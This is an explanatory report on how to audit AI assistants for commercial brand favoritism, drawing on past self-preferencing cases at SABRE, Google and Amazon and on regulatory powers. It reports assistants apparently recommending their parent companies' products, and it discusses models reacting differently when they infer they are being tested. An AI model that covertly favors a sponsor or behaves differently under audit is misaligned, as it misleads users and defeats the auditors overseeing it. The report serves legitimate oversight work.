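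Auditors can also measure whether an assistant's suspicion of being tested affects their results. They would ask the same buying questions in three versions: unchanged, with a line stating that the conversation is a test, and with a line stating that it is a test of brand favoritism. If the recommendation rates differ, the assistant's answers depend on what it infers about the audit, and the unchanged version is trustworthy only if it passes for a real request. Equal rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because a model might ignore an announced test and still react to subtler cues.

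A stronger check would compare the model's recommendations in the audit with those in real conversations, which users could donate. Real buyers ask different questions from auditors, so the conversations and audit prompts would have to be matched on product, budget and country. If the model recommended a company often to real buyers but not in matching audit prompts, that company would deserve a closer look, even if no brand swap had revealed a preference.

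## Who could run a credible audit

Anyone with an account can send an assistant two prompts and compare the answers. But a finding of favoritism can damage a company, and a clean result can protect one that deserves scrutiny, so readers need reasons to trust whoever ran the test. A credible auditor meets five conditions:

- It takes no money from the developer, the brands it measures or their competitors.
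- It has enough access for the claim it makes. Prompts and answers can establish a preference but not a payment.
- It can do the work without risking a lawsuit or losing its accounts.
- It has the technical skill to avoid mistakes such as counting "they" as a mention of EY.
- It can publish an unwelcome result, along with the prompts, raw answers and code.

No type of auditor reliably meets all five. In earlier cases of favoritism in flight listings and online search, outsiders usually found the pattern, and investigators with legal powers later learned why it existed.

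### Biased flight listings

Travel agents and competing airlines discovered the bias in SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, by using it. American's employees had learned that agents tended to book the first flight on the screen. According to Sandvig and colleagues, a group at the company practiced what employees called "screen science". The group could favor American by choosing ranking criteria that matched its flights, such as particular connecting cities. Such criteria don't name any airline, so someone who read the program without checking its results could easily have missed the bias.

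GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes what followed. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, and the Justice Department both investigated. The board's new rules, which took effect in November 1984, required unbiased displays and equal treatment in booking fees, and made the owners share the systems' data at a reasonable cost. Sandvig and colleagues add that anyone could ask for the ranking criteria and their weights.

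The rules didn't end the dispute. American and United, which owned a similar system called Apollo, set uniform fees that more than tripled the cost for some airlines. Competitors also complained that the bias continued.

GAO tried to determine how much the owners were earning. American estimated its return on SABRE at about 19% a year, while consultants for 11 competing airlines estimated it at about 66%. By agreement with the members of Congress who had requested the report, GAO relied on existing documents and did not verify the airlines' figures. It found faults in both estimates but, despite its independence and skill, could not produce its own without the companies' records.

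A notice in the Federal Register (1997) refers to a later change in Apollo's display that allegedly benefited United. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the board, abolished the rules after twenty years. The law firm Sheppard Mullin noted that this also removed the ban on biased displays. By then, US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, so the original conflict of interest had weakened. In 2016, the department introduced a narrower ban on favoring an airline without disclosing it.

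### Journalists' audits of Google and Amazon

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, audited Google using only public search results. Its *Google Search Results Prioritize Google Products Over Competitors* (2020) analyzed the results of more than 15,000 popular searches as they would appear on a phone. Google's own products and direct answers took up 41% of the first page and 63% of the top 15% of that page, roughly the first screen.

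Google called the method flawed, arguing that dictionary definitions and suggested searches shouldn't count as favoring Google and that a sample of trending searches was unrepresentative. The first objection has some merit, because a definition can be the most useful answer. Google is in a weaker position to make the second, because it had not released a random sample of searches for researchers to use.

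The next day, a congressman cited the audit at a hearing with Google's chief executive as evidence that the company had built a "walled garden" (The Markup, 2020). But the audit couldn't establish why Google arranged the page as it did.

The European Commission had already obtained that kind of evidence in an antitrust investigation. In internal emails, Google employees discussed the need to put the company's shopping-comparison service at the top of the results to attract traffic. According to an email from the following year, visits had risen from four million to ten million, mostly because of better integration with Google's search page. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

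However, access to records doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ended its own investigation in 2013 without suing over how Google displayed its own products, although some FTC staff had concluded that the practice significantly reduced traffic to competitors.

A search engine's ad positions can also favor its owner's products. Fortune (2017) reports that in a Wall Street Journal test of 25,000 searches for products such as phones and watches, products from Google and its sister companies held the top ad position more than nine times out of ten.

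Amazon's suppliers were among the first to notice that it was promoting its own brands. In ProPublica's *Amazon's New Competitive Advantage*, a consultant describes finding Amazon's coffee in the top position, above a client's. Reporters found that other companies could no longer buy that position for dozens of search terms. The consultant wouldn't name the clients because they feared Amazon would retaliate. Companies that depend on an AI assistant for customers may be equally reluctant to complain in public, so an auditor needs a way to protect its sources.

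The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021) then measured the practice on a larger scale. Its program ran 11,342 popular searches on one day, from one city, without logging in. Amazon's own brands or exclusive products appeared on the first page of 3,492 of them. In those searches, they made up 5.8% of the products but held the top position 19.5% of the time. Competing brands made up 76.9% of the products and held the top position 20.8% of the time. Sponsored listings held most of the remaining top positions.

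No public list of Amazon's brands existed, so The Markup built one. It found an undocumented connection to Amazon's website that returned the company's own brands for any search, and published the resulting list of 137,428 products, which let anyone check the classification. The analysis left out price because package sizes varied too much to compare, so lower prices might explain part of Amazon's advantage.

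Amazon replied that it did not favor its own brands and called many of the listings "merchandising placements" rather than search results, although they appeared in the same grid. The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021) reports that only 17% of 1,000 US adults expected Amazon to put its own products first.

Members of Congress asked Amazon to respond, according to The Markup's *Amazon's Advantage*. In 2023, the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon, alleging, among other things, that the company biased search results toward its own products. The lawsuit's claims went well beyond search, so the lawsuit can't be credited to the audit.

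A few months before The Markup, academics studied a different part of Amazon's site. *When the Umpire is also a Player*, presented in March 2021, examined the "related products" that Amazon recommended on pages for backpacks and batteries. According to The Markup, the paper's main finding was that sponsored recommendations were significantly more biased toward Amazon's own brands than ordinary ones were. The study was narrower, but it separated two recommendation systems that a shopper might not tell apart. An audit of an assistant should likewise separate its ads, shopping results and written advice.

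### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Legal protection | Technical skill | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | None | Complete | Strong | High | They choose what to release |
| Academics | Usually good | Prompts and answers, plus open models | Weak | High | Good |
| Journalists | Usually good | Prompts, answers and sources inside companies | Moderate | Varies | Good |
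| Consumer organizations | Good if brands don't fund them | Prompts, answers and their own product tests | Weak to moderate | High for products, varies for AI | Good |
| Commercial auditors | Weak if the developer pays | Potentially deep | Strong, by contract | High | The client often decides |
| Brand-visibility firms | Weak | Very large numbers of answers | Weak | Varies | They choose, and may sell the data |
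| Regulators | Good, but open to political pressure | Can demand records within their powers | Strong | Often limited | Confidentiality rules apply |

Only developers can routinely compare an assistant with and without a system prompt, an advertising campaign or a stage of training. They should run these comparisons before every release. But outsiders have little reason to accept a favorable result unless someone else can repeat part of the work.

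Academics can publish their methods and data, and their reputations don't usually depend on any brand. But they may rely on free computing credits from a developer, or hope to work for one. A journal can also take longer to publish a paper than a developer takes to replace the model. Journalists are faster and can protect an employee who leaks a contract. But some publishers license their articles to AI companies, and an outlet that audits a business partner should disclose the deal.

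Unlike the other outsiders, consumer organizations have independent measurements of the products themselves. If a consumer group has tested 40 washing machines, it can check whether an assistant favors a brand more than the test results justify. The group shouldn't use its own ratings as the only baseline, though, because the assistant's answers may be based on them. The assistant would then appear unbiased simply because it agreed with the group auditing it.

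Commercial auditors can get deep access through a contract, but the developer they audit also pays them. The developer could hire the most lenient firm, limit the questions or keep the report private. A contract that guarantees publication would help, as would a rule against dismissing the auditor over a bad result.

### A benchmark from a public-relations firm

Brand-visibility firms measure how often assistants mention their clients and advise those clients on how to improve the result. They have more data than most academics, but they also have a strong incentive to find that brands need their help.

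Everything-PR's *Every Major AI Assistant Favors Its Parent Company* (2026) presents a benchmark by 5W, a public-relations firm. Between January and May 2026, 5W put 32,200 prompts about the AI industry to five services in two rounds. It compared how often each service recommended its own company with how often the other services recommended that company.

| Service | Company or product it recommended | Rate relative to the comparison |
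|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, on search tools only | Perplexity | 2.4 times |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 2.0 times |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1.7 times |
| Google AI Overviews | Google | 1.6 times |
| Claude | Anthropic | 1.2 times |

Using other companies' assistants as controls is a sound design, and repeating the test months later is better than relying on a single round. But the numbers don't fully support the published conclusion. The headline presents Claude as an exception, but Claude's ratio is also above 1. The article says results held across the two rounds within a tolerance of 0.4. By that standard, Claude's 1.2 is compatible with no favoritism, but it also isn't clearly different from the 1.6 for AI Overviews. The article also gives the tolerance as 2 percentage points, which is a different measure.

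The choice of controls could also hide some favoritism. Gemini and AI Overviews both belong to Google, so if 5W used each as a control for the other, both of Google's ratios would be too low. Ratios also don't show the underlying recommendation rates, since an increase from 1% to 2% gives the same ratio as an increase from 40% to 80%.

Claude's low ratio contrasts with Parikh's survey, in which Anthropic's models recommended Claude about six times as often as other developers' models did. Parikh asked models to pick an AI assistant, while 5W asked about many parts of the AI industry. Claude may favor Anthropic on one kind of question but not the other, so neither figure shows whether it does so in general.

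The article also advises AI companies to use their code pages and research papers to gain citations, advice a firm like 5W could sell. The measurements could still be right, but readers would have more reason to trust them if 5W named any clients among the 25 AI companies it measured, published the prompts and answers, and let an outside group rerun a random sample.

### Why the developer interface isn't the app

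Most large audits use an API because it lets a program send thousands of prompts cheaply. But people who use the consumer app may get a different system prompt, a different search tool, saved memories and sometimes a different model. Results can differ greatly between the two, as in Free Systems' test, where Claude Code favored Anthropic's software far more than the same model did through the API.

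An API audit is therefore evidence about the model, and about products that other companies build on it, but not necessarily about the app. An auditor can check how well the results transfer by putting the same questions to the API and the app. With 300 different questions, the margin of error on the difference between two rates near 50% is about 8 percentage points, or somewhat less if the paired answers tend to agree. A test of that size can detect a gap like the one in Claude Code, but it can't rule out a small commercial bias.

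Personalization also complicates an audit. The Markup stayed logged out and used one location to keep its results comparable, so its audit of Amazon couldn't measure what regular customers saw. Testing assistants from new accounts has the same weakness, because those accounts have no purchase history or saved conversations. An auditor can build up several accounts with different histories, then ask the same questions from each. The test should also include new accounts, since otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the history made a difference.

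Companies can also update an app without announcing it. If an auditor tests Brooks on Monday and Asics on Thursday, an update on Tuesday could look like brand favoritism. Running both versions of each prompt within minutes of each other avoids this. Auditors can also repeat a small set of fixed questions every day to detect when the assistant's behavior changes. Many APIs let auditors request a dated version of a model, which makes an experiment easier to repeat, but the app may no longer use that version.

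### Terms of service and recognizable auditors

Websites' terms of service often forbid automated use. Sandvig and colleagues warned in 2014 that researchers who broke such terms might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. US courts have since reduced that risk. In 2020, in a case Sandvig and other researchers had brought, a federal judge concluded that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under that law. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

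Courts have accepted traditional audit studies, such as those that use fictitious job applicants, according to Urman et al. (2024). But a company can close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract. Developers could remove most of this risk by promising not to take action against auditors who follow published rules on privacy and prompt volume.

A company might also recognize the auditor. Hundreds of accounts that share a payment card, an internet address and a list of shopping questions don't look like ordinary customers. The company could route them to a version of the assistant that shows less favoritism, or fix the problem only for the questions it has seen. According to Sandvig and colleagues, Google stopped placing its own health pages first after the researcher Benjamin Edelman's findings about them received publicity.

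That was good for the public, but anyone who repeated the test afterward would have found nothing. Auditors should therefore save dated screenshots and raw answers before contacting the company, and keep some of their questions private. They can also run a small hidden audit alongside an announced one. If the announced audit shows much less favoritism, the company or its model may be responding to the auditor.

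### Scripted accounts, donated data and internal records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, lists six methods regulators can use to inspect online platforms: code audits, user surveys, scraping, API audits, scripted accounts and crowdsourced audits. In an audit for brand favoritism, the most important choice is among scripted accounts, data from real users and a company's own records.

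Scripted accounts give the auditor the most control, because the auditor can swap brands while keeping the account histories identical. They also suit subjects that people prefer not to discuss, such as debt or illness. Their main weakness is that the auditor invents the customers and their questions, which may not be the ones that trigger favoritism.

Real users can donate their conversations instead. These show what the assistant recommended to people who wanted to buy something, with their actual histories and settings. But donors are volunteers, and they don't ask matched questions, so a difference between two groups could have many causes. Useful examples can also be scarce. If one conversation in 500 is about choosing insurance, 10,000 donated conversations contain only about 20 examples. Chats can also include medical and financial details, so donors need a tool that removes those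 details before upload.

Sandvig and colleagues preferred a compromise, in which people use their own accounts to run searches that the researchers choose. SparkToro's 600 volunteers did roughly this. The method captures real settings while keeping the questions comparable, and a company can't easily tell the volunteers from its other users. Participants should save the answers automatically, because people don't reliably remember what an assistant recommended.

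Only internal records can show whether anyone planned or paid for a preference. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing commercial persuasion is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. The most useful records would be system prompts, advertising contracts, the rules for ranking shops, the instructions for people who label training data, and the results of the company's experiments.

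Even experts can struggle to tell what a system does from its source code. After Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed sharply about what it did, according to Sandvig and colleagues. People investigating the code also ran data through it to see what happened. A language model's weights are even harder to read than code. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of earlier algorithm audits, listed code auditing among the methods that deserved more attention. For assistants, though, an investigator would learn more from being allowed to run the system with one component switched off than from reading its code.

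A company may choose which records to hand over, but an investigator can compare them with outside tests. If the company hands over a neutral system prompt but its app behaves differently from the model running with that prompt, the prompt doesn't fully explain the app's behavior.

### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must also form internal safety teams by that date and set minimum standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

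These auditors will probably not look for brand favoritism. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes their task as checking whether each company's controls work. Those controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from hacking and biological and chemical threats. Mascellino doesn't mention commercial favoritism.

"Alignment" is broad enough to include a model that secretly serves a sponsor, so an auditor could ask to test for one, but a company could refuse without breaking the accord's explicit terms. Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign, although Amazon has a shopping assistant and both sell the cloud services that models recommend to programmers.

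A US executive order from June 2026 also provides for model testing, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes a classified process for assessing advanced cyber capabilities. That process would not reveal whether an assistant favored a particular insurer.

### What regulators can already demand

Some regulators have powers that fit brand favoritism much better, though often for only part of the market.

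| Power | What it provides | Whether it covers brand favoritism |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | Not by name |
| EU Digital Services Act | Vetted researchers can request data from very large platforms and search engines | Plausibly, as a consumer-protection risk |
| EU Digital Markets Act | The Commission can demand data and algorithms from gatekeepers | Yes, if a gatekeeper favors its own products in a covered service |
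| EU consumer-protection law | National authorities can make test purchases under a false identity | Yes, if the practice misleads consumers |
| UK digital markets law | The Competition and Markets Authority can make a designated company run tests | Yes, for Google's search business |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC can demand documents and testimony | Yes, if the practice may be deceptive or unfair |

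The AI Act gives the European Commission unusually deep access to general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can do so only to check whether the developer is meeting its duties under the act, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The accompanying code of practice names harmful manipulation as one such risk. Covert persuasion on a huge scale might qualify, but a mild preference for a brand such as Brooks almost certainly wouldn't.

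Under the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can obtain internal data to study systemic risks, including harm to consumer protection. This access matters because, as *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) found, outside audits had been crucial for detecting harm on social media but were hard to generalize from one platform to another. The act covers Google Search, so researchers could plausibly request data about recommendations in AI Overviews. They could request data about ChatGPT's search feature only if the European Commission designated that service under the act.

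The Digital Markets Act comes closest to giving regulators a dedicated power to investigate affiliation bias, because it bans self-preferencing and gives them access to the company's data. Its main limitation is that it doesn't cover independent chatbots such as Claude.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority could use its testing power to require Google to show some users AI Overviews with a ranking rule switched off, then compare the recommendations. This would supply the probability of a recommendation without the intervention, a term in Qiu and Mei's formula that outsiders usually can't measure. The power doesn't currently extend to the Gemini assistant.

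None of these laws requires anyone to routinely measure an assistant's brand preferences. A regulator normally needs a reason to open an investigation, and outside audits are the most likely source of one.

### Who could run which test

| Test | Best placed to run it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly recommendation rates in major markets | Brand-visibility firms | Academics, by rerunning a random sample |
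| Brand swaps and comparisons with unaffiliated models | Academics | Other research groups, using published code |
| Whether the recommended products are good | Consumer organizations | Academics, using different ratings |
| Answers that real users receive | Consumer organizations, with volunteers | Academics, using scripted accounts |
| Tips about hidden deals or pressure on brands | Journalists | Regulators |
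| Effects of system prompts, training and ads | Developers | Commercial auditors with guaranteed access |
| Contracts, payments and ranking rules | Regulators | Courts, if the company appeals |

Suppose a visibility firm notices that an assistant has begun to recommend one insurer much more often. The firm gives the raw answers to a university team, which repeats the test on new questions and in the app. The team then runs a brand swap and compares the assistant with models from other developers. Meanwhile, a consumer organization checks whether the insurer has lowered its prices or improved its claims handling.

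A university could test an assistant regularly and, if it starts recommending a product more often, check whether the product has improved. If it has, the assistant may just be giving good advice. If it hasn't, and only this assistant changed, the university publishes its data and a regulator asks the developer for its contracts, system prompts and records of recent updates. The regulator can then investigate whether somebody paid without repeating the university's thousands of prompts.

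This arrangement would still need funding, because nobody is currently obliged to pay for the university's part. The cheapest source would be the companies being audited, but they shouldn't choose the auditor. The largest operators could pay into a common fund that an independent board controls. The board would select the auditors, decide which markets they test, and require them to publish every result, including findings of no favoritism.
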